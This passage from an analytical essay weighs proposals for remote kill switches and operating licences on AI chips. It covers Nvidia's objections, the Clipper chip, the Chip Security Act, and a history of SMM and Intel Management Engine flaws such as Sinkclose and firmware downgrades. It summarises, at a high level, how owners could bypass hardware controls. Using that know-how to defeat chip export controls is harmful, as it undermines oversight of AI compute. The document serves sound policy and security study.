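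Nvidia replied in August with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, in which it denies that its GPUs contain any such control and opposes adding one. It points out that its GPUs are used in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. Nvidia argues that good security layers several safeguards so that no single flaw can bring a system down, whereas a built-in switch would be a single point of failure. Governments and companies have also treated vulnerabilities as things to repair. When researchers found Spectre and Meltdown, two serious processor flaws, the industry worked quickly to remove the risk. In Nvidia's view, a mandatory switch would be a deliberate vulnerability that the owner could never remove.

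Nvidia also rejects the comparison with a phone's remote-wipe function, because that function is optional and the phone's user controls it. It says a kill switch is like a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

Nvidia has a commercial interest here, since foreign customers may avoid chips that Washington can disable. Some of its examples, such as game consoles and casino machines, also fall outside what supporters propose, which is to put the controls on high-end data-centre chips. In its statement, Nvidia objects to controls that could disable GPUs remotely "without user knowledge and consent", but a buyer of a chip with an operating licence could know the terms in advance. Such a chip has no stop command for an outsider to send, but an attacker could still stop it by interrupting the supply of licences.

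### What happened to the Clipper chip

Nvidia cites as historical evidence the Clipper chip, which the U.S. government introduced in 1993. The National Security Agency had designed it to encrypt telephone calls while letting the authorities listen with legal permission. Two government agencies would each hold half of each chip's unique key, so that neither could decrypt a call alone. Nvidia says that researchers discovered fundamental flaws that could let malicious parties tamper with the system, and that the backdoor undermined users' confidence.

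The best-known flaw let Clipper's own users get around its controls, rather than letting an outsider break in. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could keep the chip's strong encryption while preventing the government from recovering their keys. The chip was supposed to refuse to work unless each call carried valid data for the authorities. But it tested that data with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values, so a false version could pass.

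Clipper is better evidence for the first objection than for the one Nvidia is making. A specialist agency designed a tamper-resistant chip to enforce a rule on its users, and an outside researcher found a way around the rule soon after the chip came out. Nobody had to steal the agencies' keys, so the case is weak evidence about how well a government can guard them. Clipper better supports Nvidia's point about confidence, because the public largely rejected the chip and the government abandoned it within a few years. But the comparison is imperfect even there, because Clipper would have exposed private conversations, while a simple operating licence gives the authority no access to what the chip is computing.

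### Stolen keys, lost keys and withheld licences

A thief with a licensing authority's private key could keep chips running without approval, and under Petrie's design the authority could not replace the matching public key in chips already sold. But the thief could not use the key to turn chips off. Stealing a key for signing firmware updates would be more dangerous and much closer to the attack Nvidia fears, because the thief might be able to install firmware that stopped the chips or interfered with their work.

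An attacker who destroyed every copy of the licensing key would shut the chips down. A government that controlled the licensing authority could shut down a chosen country's chips by refusing to renew their licences during a trade dispute or a war. Baker and colleagues warn that building enforcement into chips raises the risk of such hostile use, and recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

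Supporters would split the signing key among several holders, but for a given number of holders, making the key harder to steal makes it easier to destroy. Suppose that five parties each hold a share and any three can sign together. A thief has to obtain three shares, and a saboteur has to destroy three to make signing impossible. If all five had to sign, the thief would need five shares but the saboteur only one. With *n* holders, of whom *k* must sign, the thief needs *k* shares and the saboteur *n* − *k* + 1. These add up to *n* + 1, so the only way to make both attacks harder is to add more holders. Backup copies make a share harder to destroy but give a thief more targets.

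The same arithmetic applies when the holders are governments. If three of five must sign, it takes three governments withholding their signatures to cut off another country. A country outside the group has no say, so a split key protects it only if the members disagree.

Longer licences would protect owners against interruptions. Suppose licences last 30 days, expire on evenly spread dates, and are renewed only when they run out. A three-day failure at the authority would then stop about a tenth of the chips, whereas with one-day licences it would stop all of them. But if the authority decided to shut down every chip, the 30-day licences would still have an average of 15 days left.

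Baker and colleagues suggest another arrangement, in which the country that owns the chips issues its own licences through a small, known set of approving chips. The other side would monitor all communication with the approving chips and so learn which licences the country had issued. Spare approving chips, stored in secure places, would protect the country if someone sabotaged the first set. This largely removes the danger of one state switching off another's computers, but only by giving up the off-switch, since nobody outside the country could refuse a licence.

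### The dispute over the Chip Security Act

Congress has concentrated on a much milder measure, the Chip Security Act, which is meant to detect AI chips that have been smuggled abroad. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat and former physicist, introduced it in May 2025. According to Reuters, Foster had first wanted regulators to write rules both for tracking chips and for preventing unlicensed chips from starting up. The bill before Congress covers only tracking.

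The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025) records a committee vote of 42 to 0 in favour of the bill. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) dates the House Foreign Affairs Committee's approval to 26 March 2026 and estimates about $12 million in spending through 2031. In June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) offered a version for the annual defence bill. That version would require exported AI chips to have, within a year of its becoming law, a "chip security mechanism" that could reveal whether someone had diverted them. The mechanism could be a site inspection, a reliable company's statement that it can account for all the chips, or a location check by "ping".

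In a location check of this kind, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. Location checks share one of the off-switch's weaknesses, because the chip normally has to prove its identity by signing its reply with a key. As with attestation, an owner who extracted the key could answer from a computer in an approved country while the chip ran somewhere else.

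They are not off-switches. Under Huizenga's text, regulators could require a report to the Commerce Department when a check fails, but the chip would keep working, and officials would have to find it or punish the seller by other means. The text also states that it does not direct the department to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or location checks that need hardware changes. Geofencing would make a chip work only in certain places. The department would have to study stronger measures later, including ways to prevent unauthorised use. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* similarly describes a draft that avoided mandatory kill switches and left chip throttling to a later feasibility study.

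In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed even this version, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that supports the bill, answers that Nvidia itself had described software location checks as technically feasible to develop and that working prototypes already run on H100s. It also objects to trade associations' demand that the technology be validated at global scale before the law takes effect, since that would require deploying it.

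Foster says that Nvidia was more forthcoming in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises an interview he gave to MIT Technology Review in November. He recalled that when the tracking requirements came up in technical discussions, Nvidia's representatives said "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account. This is one sponsor's memory of private conversations, though it fits what Nvidia has since done. His account concerns only tracking and does not indicate that the company thinks it could build a secure off-switch.

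Other companies supported the bill. Perlo (2026), in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, reported in June that a group of firms specialising in tracking sensitive shipments had endorsed it, though they might gain business from it. Some critics thought the bill too weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, complained that the committee's version called for "periodic" inspections, when random ones would be harder to prepare for, and made inspection only one of several options.

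Nvidia has built its own location check. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* describes optional software that can indicate which country a processor is in. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made the tool, called Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) based outside the United States. According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), it will verify the identity and location of Nvidia's products for government audits. In its 2025 statement, Nvidia had favoured software tools that work with the user's knowledge and consent. The neoclouds will know about the check, but they can no longer decline it without breaking Nvidia's rules.

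Three days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with the company's chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed the same day to attach the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills to the defence bill. Faisal (2026) wrote on 4 December in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that congressional leaders could release the package within days.

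Foster plans to return to his original idea in 2027. Newsroom America reports that his next bill would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and someone would have to verify the licence before the chip could connect. Unlike the Chip Security Act, this bill would require something close to an off-switch.

### Where the views part

Some of the disagreement is political, such as which governments should hold the keys. The rest depends on questions of fact:

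1. Can firmware beneath the operating system keep out someone who already controls the operating system? A licence check in firmware is of little use otherwise.
2. Is a separate processor with its own firmware a safer place for the check, or does it give attackers another way into the machine?
3. Can a chip accept licences and updates from outside without a malicious message taking it over?
4. Are small, certified security chips much harder to break than large processors? Supporters of a guarantee processor expect them to be.
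5. How long do protections last when the attacker owns the machine, and does each further chip cost as much to unlock as the first?
6. How long do serious flaws go unnoticed, and how often can manufacturers repair them in devices they have already sold?
7. Can an authority keep its signing keys secret for as long as the chips remain useful?
8. How much faster or cheaper does an AI system make the search for flaws, and does it help defenders as much as attackers?

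## Does a more privileged processor mode stay out of reach? System Management Mode

A licence check in firmware would have to hold against an owner who already controls the operating system. Intel and AMD x86 processors have a mode that is meant to be out of the operating system's reach, called System Management Mode (SMM). *20 Years of Power, Privilege, and Peril in x86 System Management Mode* (Louka and Van Bulck, 2026) is the first comprehensive survey of attacks on SMM, and it divides their history into three eras. Early attackers exploited wrong settings, while later ones exploited sophisticated flaws in the software that runs in SMM. Automated tools for analysing that software have also become more important.

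Louka and Van Bulck also note that academics have studied SMM much less than Intel's SGX enclaves or AMD's SEV, which protects a cloud customer's virtual machines. Much of the evidence comes from company disclosures and talks by hackers. There are therefore probably more flaws than the known ones.

### What SMM does

Intel designed SMM for jobs that must be done whichever operating system the customer installs. OpenSecurityTraining's *Advanced x86* lists power and battery management, hardware control, and the computer maker's proprietary code. OSDev Wiki's *System Management Mode* gives the power button as an example. When someone presses it, the firmware switches the machine off at once if no operating system has taken charge. Otherwise, the firmware only records the press, and the operating system can save open files before it cuts the power.

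The processor can enter SMM only through a system management interrupt. When one occurs, the processor saves its complete state, runs firmware called a handler, and then restores what it saved. The operating system resumes as if it had not been interrupted, apart from anything the handler changed. While the handler runs, it can read and write all of the computer's memory and control every device.

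The handler sits in a reserved area of memory called SMRAM. At start-up the firmware copies the handler there and then locks the area, so that nothing outside SMM can read or change it until the next restart. Help Net Security's *Attacking SMM memory via Intel CPU cache poisoning* says that the firmware "can (and should)" set this lock. The hardware provides the lock, but it protects SMRAM only if the firmware turns it on.

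SMM also came to be used for security. A computer stores its firmware in a flash chip on the circuit board, and malware that can rewrite this chip survives a reinstall of the operating system. According to *Dealing with Untrusted Input in SMM* (2017), from the open-source firmware project coreboot, some computers allow changes to the chip's write protection only from SMM. CERT/CC, which coordinates vulnerability reports, says that SMM also performs start-up checks similar to those of secure boot.

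The firmware in the flash chip sets up SMM each time the computer starts, and SMM then protects the flash chip, so each depends on the other. An attacker who gets into SMM may be able to rewrite the firmware, which would put the attacker's code back into SMM at every start. *SmmPack* (2024) describes how attackers can then disable the security mechanisms of both the operating system and the hypervisor. A licence check in rewritable firmware would have the same problem, because it would be only as secure as whatever stops the owner from replacing the firmware.

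### The lock that nobody had set

Duflot, Etiemble and Grumelard published the first academic attack in 2006, in *Using CPU System Management Mode to Circumvent Operating System Security Functions*. Two of the three worked for the French government's information-security directorate.

Duflot and colleagues chose to attack OpenBSD, an operating system known for its attention to security. On most systems of the time, the administrator could already do anything, so breaking into SMM would have gained an attacker little. At OpenBSD's highest security level, however, even the administrator could not write freely to memory, and nobody could lower the level without restarting the machine. They lowered it anyway by replacing the SMM handler with their own. To do this, they needed an administrator's account and the hardware access that OpenBSD allowed for its graphical display.

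The lock on SMRAM would have stopped them, but the firmware had not set it on any of the computers they tested. They stressed that the processor and chipset had no flaw and behaved as their makers intended. OpenBSD's designers had not allowed for a hardware feature that their system did not use, and the firmware makers had left it unlocked. By then SMM had been in Intel's mainline processors for 13 years.

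The fix was easy on new computers because the firmware only had to set the lock early in start-up. Duflot and colleagues expected updating every PC already in use to be much harder. They suggested that the operating system could set the lock if the firmware had not. This would protect owners who wanted SMM closed, but it would not stop an owner who was trying to get in, since they could leave the lock unset.

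### Ways round a closed lock

The lock could fail even when the firmware had set it. In March 2009, Duflot and the security company Invisible Things Lab separately reported a way around it on Intel systems. The lock controlled access to the memory itself, but the attack went through the cache, a small, fast memory where the processor keeps copies of recently used data. Someone who controlled the operating system could use the attack to read SMRAM and run code there. Invisible Things Lab's *Attacking SMM Memory via Intel® CPU Cache Poisoning* (2009) describes this as the company's third attack on SMM in ten months.

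eWeek reported that Intel employees had apparently written about this class of weakness in 2005, four years before the two teams published. Cert-IST's *Vulnerability in the Intel processor cache* describes how Intel worked with firmware makers on workarounds. Intel said many recent systems were already protected, but Invisible Things Lab found that some recent Intel motherboards were not.

The company's researchers also used weaknesses in SMM against Intel's Trusted Execution Technology (TXT), which was supposed to let a computer start in a trustworthy state. Wojtczuk and Rutkowska describe a practical attack that bypassed the trusted start-up process in *Attacking Intel® Trusted Execution Technology*. In a blog post that month, Invisible Things Lab called TXT "pretty much useless without protection from SMM attacks", but told ordinary users not to worry about SMM at all, because criminals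 were succeeding with conventional malware in the operating system.

This distinction explains why the security industry could treat SMM flaws as a minor problem for years. Most attackers can steal passwords or files without going below the operating system. TXT was different because it was meant to give assurance that did not depend on the software above it. An off-switch would need to give the same kind of assurance.

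*The Memory Sinkhole* (Domas, 2015) described a more fundamental flaw, an error in the x86 design that had been hidden for 20 years and let the operating system's kernel break into SMM. It affected Intel's Sandy Bridge processors, released in 2011, and earlier generations. The cause was a feature that Intel had kept to support older software.

### When the handlers are at fault

Around the same time, researchers found many flaws in the handlers. A handler often has to act on requests from the operating system, and some handlers trusted data or code from outside SMRAM. An attacker who controlled that data or code could use the handler to get into SMM without touching the lock. The flaws affected laptops from Lenovo, Dell, HP and other makers. Packet Storm's *Exploiting SMM Callout Vulnerabilities In Lenovo Firmware* notes that firmware developers already knew about the problem and that Duflot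 had described the same attacks years earlier.

The error affected both coreboot and firmware built on the Unified Extensible Firmware Interface (UEFI), the standard that replaced BIOS in most PCs and servers. Separate developers had therefore made the same kind of mistake in separate code. This matters for Petrie's proposal to put several kinds of licence-checking block in each chip, because teams that all have to solve the same awkward problem, such as how to handle an untrusted request safely, may produce similar flaws.

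Requiring signed firmware did not solve the problem either. *Defeating Signed BIOS Enforcement*, a paper from the US research organisation MITRE, describes two ways to write unauthorised firmware to some computers that were supposed to accept only signed updates. One exploited a flaw in Dell's update routine, and the other attacked Intel's protections directly. *Co-processor-based Behavior Monitoring* (2018) points out that even working signature checks cannot prevent an attacker from exploiting a flaw in genuine firmware while it is running.

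### Sinkclose

In August 2024, Enrique Nissim and Krzysztof Okupski of the security company IOActive disclosed the most serious known SMM flaw, which they called Sinkclose. By their account, it affected AMD processors going back to 2006. That probably meant hundreds of millions of chips. The summary of their conference talk, *AMD Sinkclose* (Nissim and Okupski, 2024), describes it as a flaw in the silicon that had apparently gone unnoticed for nearly two decades.

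According to AMD's *SMM Lock Bypass*, Sinkclose was possible because the processor did not properly check a change to one of its internal settings. A program with the privileges of the operating system's core could therefore alter SMM's configuration even while the SMM lock was on, and might then run its own code in SMM. Dark Reading's *AMD Issues Updates for Silicon-Level 'SinkClose' Processor Flaw* traces the flaw to a feature that AMD had kept for compatibility with an older way of managing memory. Intel's 2015 flaw had a similar origin.

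Old features are risky because a lock has to cover every route into the memory, including routes that hardly anyone still uses. Designers keep these features so that old software will still run, and customers rarely notice them. They can create an exception to the lock that nobody thinks to test. The first generation of a licence-checking circuit would have no old software to support, but the fourth or fifth might have to accept licences in formats the authority introduced ten years earlier.

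AMD played down the danger by pointing out that an attacker would first need control of the operating system's core. Someone with that access can already read, change or erase everything on the computer. AMD compared the flaw to a way of breaking into a bank's safe deposit boxes that a burglar could use only after getting past the alarms, the guards and the vault door.

That answer is reasonable for a company worried about outside hackers, but it doesn't help an off-switch. The owner of a data centre has the operating system's highest privileges from the day the server arrives, so they are already past most of the bank's defences. The remaining barrier is expertise, and Dark Reading judged that exploiting Sinkclose took a knowledge of AMD's architecture that probably only a state would have. But once somebody has written a working Sinkclose exploit, others can use it with far less skill and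 without physical access to the chip.

AMD sent its first fixes to computer makers months before the public disclosure on 9 August. The dates below, from AMD, show when it released each fix to those makers, so owners may have received it later.

| Products | AMD's fixes in 2024 |
|---|---|
| EPYC server processors, first to fourth generation | Quick fix on 3 May; full firmware from 4 April to 11 July |
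| Instinct MI300A accelerator | 15 May |
| Threadripper processors for high-end desktops and workstations | 23 May to 26 July |
| Laptop processors | 3 July to 7 August |
| Other desktop processors | 30 July to 17 October |
| Embedded processors | 15 July to 30 October |

The quick fix for servers was an update to microcode, the processor's internal low-level instructions. Operators could load it without replacing the firmware, but some embedded devices had no fix until 82 days after the disclosure. AMD expected no loss of performance, so this repair did not involve the tradeoff between speed and security that worries Baker and colleagues.

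AMD at first decided not to patch some popular older chips, saying that certain products were "outside our software support window" (Tom's Hardware, *AMD won't patch all chips affected by severe data theft vulnerability*, 2024). These included the Ryzen 3000 desktop processors, but AMD soon changed its mind (TechRadar, *AMD changes its mind, says it will patch more Ryzen chips*) and released a fix for them in mid-August. In October it added some Ryzen 2000 processors. Its list still contains nothing older than the first EPYC generation, which went on sale in 2017. If Nissim and Okupski are right that the flaw affects chips going back to 2006, AMD has not listed a fix for about eleven years' worth of chips.

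AI hardware can have the same flaws as PCs. The list includes the MI300A, a data-centre accelerator that combines a GPU with x86 processor cores in one package, and those cores include SMM. Nvidia's H100 has no SMM, so Sinkclose could not directly defeat a licence check inside that GPU. It could still matter if an AMD processor in the same server ran part of the check or protected the check's firmware.

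Sinkclose did not affect Intel's chips. Intel's *Sinkclose* (2024) says the company identified SMM as a likely target more than a decade earlier and hardened its products accordingly. This claim has some support, since the 2015 flaw affected only Intel's older generations, and Domas, who discovered it, now works for Intel. But the statement covers only Sinkclose and does not show that SMM on an Intel computer is secure, because much of the code that runs there comes from other companies.

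AMD's record also shows that a lack of known flaws can be misleading. Two years before Sinkclose, IOActive's *Exploring the security configuration of AMD platforms* noted that nearly all public work on SMM concerned Intel. IOActive's researchers built a tool for AMD machines and found that a long-forgotten class of flaw gave them full control of SMM on an Acer laptop.

### Firmware implants in real attacks

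Firmware has also been a target in real attacks. Louka and Van Bulck mention persistent SMM malware linked to states, and several other implants have targeted UEFI firmware or the start-up process more broadly. The best known is LoJax, from 2018. The security company ESET discovered it and attributed it to Sednit, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence.

*Securing UEFI* (Sarvepalli, 2023), a paper from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, explains why attackers target firmware. Malware there can survive a restart or a reinstallation of the operating system, few security products can inspect it, and fixes arrive slowly. The paper gives MoonBounce and BlackLotus as more recent examples of malware that uses UEFI to stay on a machine. BlackLotus gets past secure boot by installing genuine, signed start-up software with a known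 flaw, which it then exploits.

None of these cases shows an attacker defeating a locked SMM to escape a restriction on the machine's owner. The known implants have also been easier to detect than the invisible ones researchers warn about. Sarvepalli writes that they have mostly targeted conspicuous parts of the firmware, and that Microsoft has published several ways for an administrator to detect BlackLotus. AMD says LoJax is stealthy but not invisible or impossible to remove.

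For an off-switch, it matters whether an inspector could detect such an implant, because the person hiding it would be an owner who had bypassed a licence check, rather than a spy. Breaking into SMM through software leaves no cut mesh or broken seal, so the tamper-evident enclosures that supporters propose would not reveal it. Inspectors would have to examine the firmware itself, preferably without relying on what the computer reports about it. Sarvepalli says that many manufacturers make such examination difficult.

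### Code from many suppliers

Inspectors would also need to know what the firmware should contain, and even the company whose name is on the computer may not know. According to Sarvepalli, companies such as Dell and Lenovo typically write less than 10% of the firmware in their products. The rest passes through a chain of chip makers, specialist firmware companies and contract manufacturers, who may modify it. Few computer makers can supply a nearly complete list of the firmware's components.

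A typical PC's firmware has about 50 modules for the earliest stage of start-up and 180 for the next. They all run with high privileges and are not isolated from one another, so a flaw in one may expose the rest. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 230 modules independently had a 99% chance of containing no serious flaw. The chance that all of them were sound would be 0.99²³⁰, or about 10%. With five modules of the same quality, it would be 95%. This is why supporters of a separate guarantee processor want its code to be small.

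In October 2022, someone leaked the firmware source code for Intel's Alder Lake processors, which let outsiders examine this supply chain. *Stepping Insyde System Management Mode* (2023), from the security company NCC Group, says the firmware combined Intel's reference code, code from the firmware company Insyde, and the open-source project EDK II. An NCC Group researcher searched the leaked files and found vulnerabilities in several of Insyde's SMM modules. These modules were part of the firmware for recent Intel chips, whose hardware Sinkclose did not affect.

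A flaw in shared code can affect many manufacturers. In October, ServerNews' *В UEFI найдена критическая уязвимость* (2026) reported a critical vulnerability in EDK II, which the firmware suppliers AMI, Insyde and Phoenix all use. It lets an attacker run code before the operating system starts and particularly threatens machines that start up over a network. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Most data centers and servers on the planet could be vulnerable*, reported that corrected code was already available. Manufacturers were still releasing updates in December. The flaw is in the start-up code rather than SMM, but it shows how long a mistake can last in code that many companies depend on. It was 18 years old when AI models from Google and Anthropic found it independently, according to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026).

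Even a careful owner has trouble checking SMM from outside. *Enumerating System Management Interrupts* (Pey, 2024) proposed listing the interrupts that a running system responds to and comparing them with the firmware supplier's records. This would help only if those records were complete. *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025), which proposes a way to verify a computer's software by timing it, describes SMM firmware as "largely a black box" and impossible to validate.

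*SmmPack* proposes encrypting SMM modules with a key held in the computer's TPM, so that attackers cannot easily study them for flaws. That might delay an attacker, but it would also hinder independent researchers, who have found most of the flaws in this history. Secret code would be a serious drawback in a licence check that rival governments both have to trust.

### How much hardening has helped

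SMM is harder to attack now than it was in 2006. Louka and Van Bulck describe a shift from wrong settings to complex software flaws, which suggests that manufacturers have closed many of the easy routes. Intel credits CHIPSEC, a tool that checks whether a computer's protections are switched on. The Acer laptop shows that some manufacturers still got these settings wrong long after the problem was known.

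Processor makers have also limited the damage a faulty handler can do. One protection stops SMM from running code outside its own memory, which blocks the simplest way to exploit the handler flaws of the 2010s. Pujos (2018), in *Code Check(mate) in SMM*, found a way past it on a fairly new machine, but the method also required leaked information about the system. Microsoft goes further in *System Management Mode deep dive*, a post carried by malware.news that presents isolating SMM as a way to harden the whole computer. Isolation is meant to restrict what SMM can reach, so that an attacker who gets in no longer controls everything above it.

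This kind of isolation guards against possible attacks from SMM, which security designers had once proposed as a safe place for trusted code. *Aurora* (2018), for example, proposed using an SMM handler to provide trusted services to enclaves. It assumed that the handler would be safe from corruption after start-up "when properly configured". On AMD processors of the time, proper configuration would not have been enough, because Sinkclose worked even with the lock on.

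Nissim and Okupski credit firmware makers with delivering fixes faster than before, but say this is not enough when the flaw is in the processor. Defenders are also getting better at finding mistakes in the handlers. *SmuFuzz* (May 2026) automatically feeds SMM code large numbers of unusual inputs to find a type of memory error that is common because manufacturers usually write this code in programming languages that do not prevent it.

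A licence check could avoid several of SMM's weaknesses because it would not need to manage batteries or run code from a dozen suppliers, and it could accept a single type of message in a fixed format. But the history gives little support for putting it in a privileged mode of the main processor, where it would share memory and old hardware features with the system it was meant to restrain. *Co-processor-based Behavior Monitoring* proposes using a separate, isolated processor to watch SMM for signs of attack. The same separation could protect a licence check, provided the extra processor's own firmware was secure.

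## Can a separate management processor be trusted? Intel's Management Engine and server controllers

Intel has put the Management Engine (ME) in nearly all its chipsets since 2008. SMM runs briefly on the main processor, but the ME has its own processor, memory and operating system. It runs whenever the circuit board has power, even if the computer is switched off. It also starts the main processor, so a recent Intel computer will not start without valid ME firmware.

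Intel's Management Engine (ME) is part of the chip that carries almost all communication between the processor and external devices, according to *How to Hack a Turned-Off Computer, or Running Unsigned Code*, by Mark Ermolov and Maxim Goryachy of the security company Positive Technologies. The ME can alter network traffic and the picture on the screen, and it has full access to about 50 internal devices, most of which the main processor cannot use.

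The ME is more similar to flexHEG's guarantee processor than any other mass-market component. Both are separate from the processor they supervise, run signed firmware and can keep the rest of the machine from working. The ME even enforces some rules against the computer's owner, such as the copy protection that streaming services rely on for high-definition films. But Intel keeps the ME's firmware closed, while supporters of flexHEG want outsiders to audit its firmware. Intel also uses the ME for many other functions, including a firmware TPM and the remote management of office PCs.

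### A login that needed no password

The remote-management feature, Active Management Technology (AMT), lets a company's technicians switch PCs on and off or reinstall their operating systems over the network. According to *Silent Bob is Silent*, researchers at the security company Embedi found a way past its login in mid-February 2017. Threatpost reported that they thought the cause was probably a programmer's mistake.

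Intel (2017) disclosed the flaw on 1 May and scored its severity at 9.8 out of 10. An attacker needed only network access to take control of a PC with AMT set up. If AMT was not set up, an ordinary user of the machine could set it up and take control that way. The flaw affected business PCs with first- to seventh-generation Core processors, so it was about seven years old when Embedi found it. It did not affect consumer PCs or servers with Intel's server version of the firmware.

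The danger was more limited than some headlines suggested. A developer who blogs as mjg59 pointed out that most Intel systems come without AMT, and that it is turned off on most of the rest. He also saw no sign that the flaw let anyone run their own code on the ME. But an attacker could still use AMT's normal functions to, for example, turn off secure boot and install a start-up program with a backdoor.

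Intel wrote the fix, but owners had to get it from their computer's manufacturer. Intel's advisory links to the update pages of about a dozen companies. In 2020 Intel disclosed another AMT flaw with a severity score of 9.8, which its own employees had found. Intel knew of no attacks that used the flaw, according to Threatpost's *Critical Intel Active Management Technology Flaw Allows Privilege Escalation*.

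A licence-checking processor would not need a login page or a way to reinstall operating systems. The AMT flaws are therefore a better argument against giving such a processor extra duties than against having one.

### Flaws in the engine's own firmware

Ermolov and Goryachy count only three ME vulnerabilities that were public before the summer of 2017. Only one, from 2009, let an attacker run code on the ME. The ME kept some of its data in a reserved part of the computer's main memory, and researchers found a way to inject code there. Intel responded by encrypting that data and checking it for changes.

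The list was short partly because the ME was hard to study. Early versions ran on an unfamiliar type of processor, and Intel later compressed the firmware with unpublished tables. In 2015 it moved the ME to an x86 processor and a modified version of the MINIX operating system. Researchers could then use their ordinary tools, and Positive Technologies worked out the compression. On 27 June 2017, Ermolov and Goryachy reported a flaw that let them run their own code on the ME. Intel then reviewed the firmware in depth and, on 20 November, disclosed eight vulnerabilities.

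Intel signs nearly everything the ME reads, but the flaw Ermolov and Goryachy found involved one of the few unsigned exceptions. Intel (2017) warned that a successful attacker could run code that neither the user nor the operating system would see. The attacker could also impersonate the ME, so its attestations could no longer be trusted. The most serious flaws affected chips from 2015 onwards, including Xeon server processors.

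Seven of the eight flaws required local or physical access, and the other required administrator rights over the network. As with Sinkclose, these conditions keep out most strangers but not the owner. To exploit the flaw they found, Ermolov and Goryachy had to change the part of the flash chip that holds the ME's firmware. Computer makers are supposed to prevent software from writing to that part, but many had not done so. Someone with physical access can always overwrite it.

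Intel planned no fix for the oldest affected versions, which it no longer supported. On newer machines, an owner could undo the fix by physically restoring the old firmware, because its signature was still valid and the boot ROM did not check for a newer version. In February 2020, Intel acknowledged this as a known physical attack on ME versions up to 11.x.

Some later chipsets have a hardware feature that blocks such downgrades. Intel (2020) lists several chipsets without it, including those for Skylake PCs and for Purley, a family of servers that the 2017 flaws affected. CNAS wants AI chips to reject outdated firmware. The ME's history suggests that manufacturers would have to build this protection into the first generation of chips, because an update cannot reliably add it if the owner can remove the update.

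### A mistake in the boot ROM

The third case, CVE-2019-0090, was a flaw in the ME's boot ROM. For several hundred microseconds after each reset, a protection on the ME's memory stayed off, so another component in the chipset could read or change that memory.

Intel (2019) disclosed the flaw in May 2019, gave it a severity score of 7.1, and said that exploiting it required physical access. An Intel partner had found it first, and Positive Technologies reported it later. Intel's firmware fix closed only one route to the flaw, according to ITPro's *Intel ‘unable to fix’ critical hardware-encoded CPU flaw*. In March 2020, Positive Technologies announced in *Unfixable vulnerability in Intel chipsets threatens users and content rightsholders* that no firmware update could remove the underlying mistake. The mistake affected most Intel chipsets from the previous five years.

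Intel agreed that it could not patch the ROM in those chipsets. Its updates are instead meant to block access to the ME's memory while the guard is off. Newer chipsets have the guard on from the start. Intel also stressed that Positive Technologies had demonstrated the attack under limited conditions, on a machine whose maker had not applied the final factory locks.

The flaw mattered because it threatened Intel's method of recovering from other flaws. Each chipset contains a secret key. At start-up, the boot ROM combines this key with the firmware's security version number to produce further keys, then blocks access to the chipset key. If attackers exploit a flaw in version 1 of the firmware, Intel can release version 2 and send it a new attestation key. Receiving that attestation key requires another key that only version 2 can produce, so the secrets the attackers stole become useless.

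An attacker who obtained the chipset key could calculate the keys for every later version. Intel says secure recovery is impossible once someone has compromised the ROM. An authority could use the same method to force owners to update a licence-checking chip, by issuing licences only to the latest firmware. That scheme would also depend on an uncompromised boot ROM.

The ME's server firmware can manage a machine's power use, and Intel also warns that after an attack the server might no longer obey the administrator's power limits. An operator who relied on those limits to slow down an AI system could lose that control.

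It is less clear that an owner could have exploited this flaw on many machines. *Last barrier destroyed, or compromise of Fuse Encryption Key* describes how researchers at Positive Technologies used it to extract the ROM's code from one generation of chipsets. They never managed to demonstrate stealing the secret keys this way, because the attack depended on timing and was unreliable. They call the ME's architecture highly reliable and blame mistakes in Intel's implementation.

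Intel protected the keys further by encrypting each chipset's secrets with a hardware key, but it used the same hardware key for a whole generation, according to *Intel x86 Root of Trust* (jake, 2020). A single flaw that exposed the hardware key could therefore weaken this protection across the generation. Ermolov later found a way past this layer on some Atom, Celeron and Pentium chips that Intel no longer makes. The method built on flaws that Intel had already patched and required local access but no soldering. Positive Technologies says Intel rejected the report and declined to act.

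### The setting that disables most of the engine

Many users wanted to get rid of the ME. Critics called it a backdoor, which Intel denied, and security experts worried about undiscovered flaws. Owners could not simply remove it, because the main processor would not start without it.

In August 2017, Ermolov and Goryachy described a partial solution in Positive Technologies' *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode*. Intel gives motherboard makers software for configuring the ME, and copies were available online. In its files, the researchers found a reserved setting whose comment mentioned "High Assurance Platform", a security programme linked to the US National Security Agency. When they switched the setting on, the ME started the computer as usual and then stopped responding.

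Intel confirmed the connection and said that equipment makers had asked for the change because a customer was evaluating the government programme. It added that the modifications "underwent a limited validation cycle and are not an officially supported configuration". Ermolov and Goryachy believed that the purpose was to reduce the risk of leaks, a typical concern for government agencies. The Register's *Intel ME controller chip has secret kill switch* (2017) likewise suggested that the NSA might want to turn off a feature that posed a security risk.

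Ordinary customers soon wanted the same option. By the end of 2017, the laptop makers Purism and System76 had announced plans to use the setting. Dell was already selling laptops with an inoperable ME by custom order, but said it had never meant to offer them to the general public.

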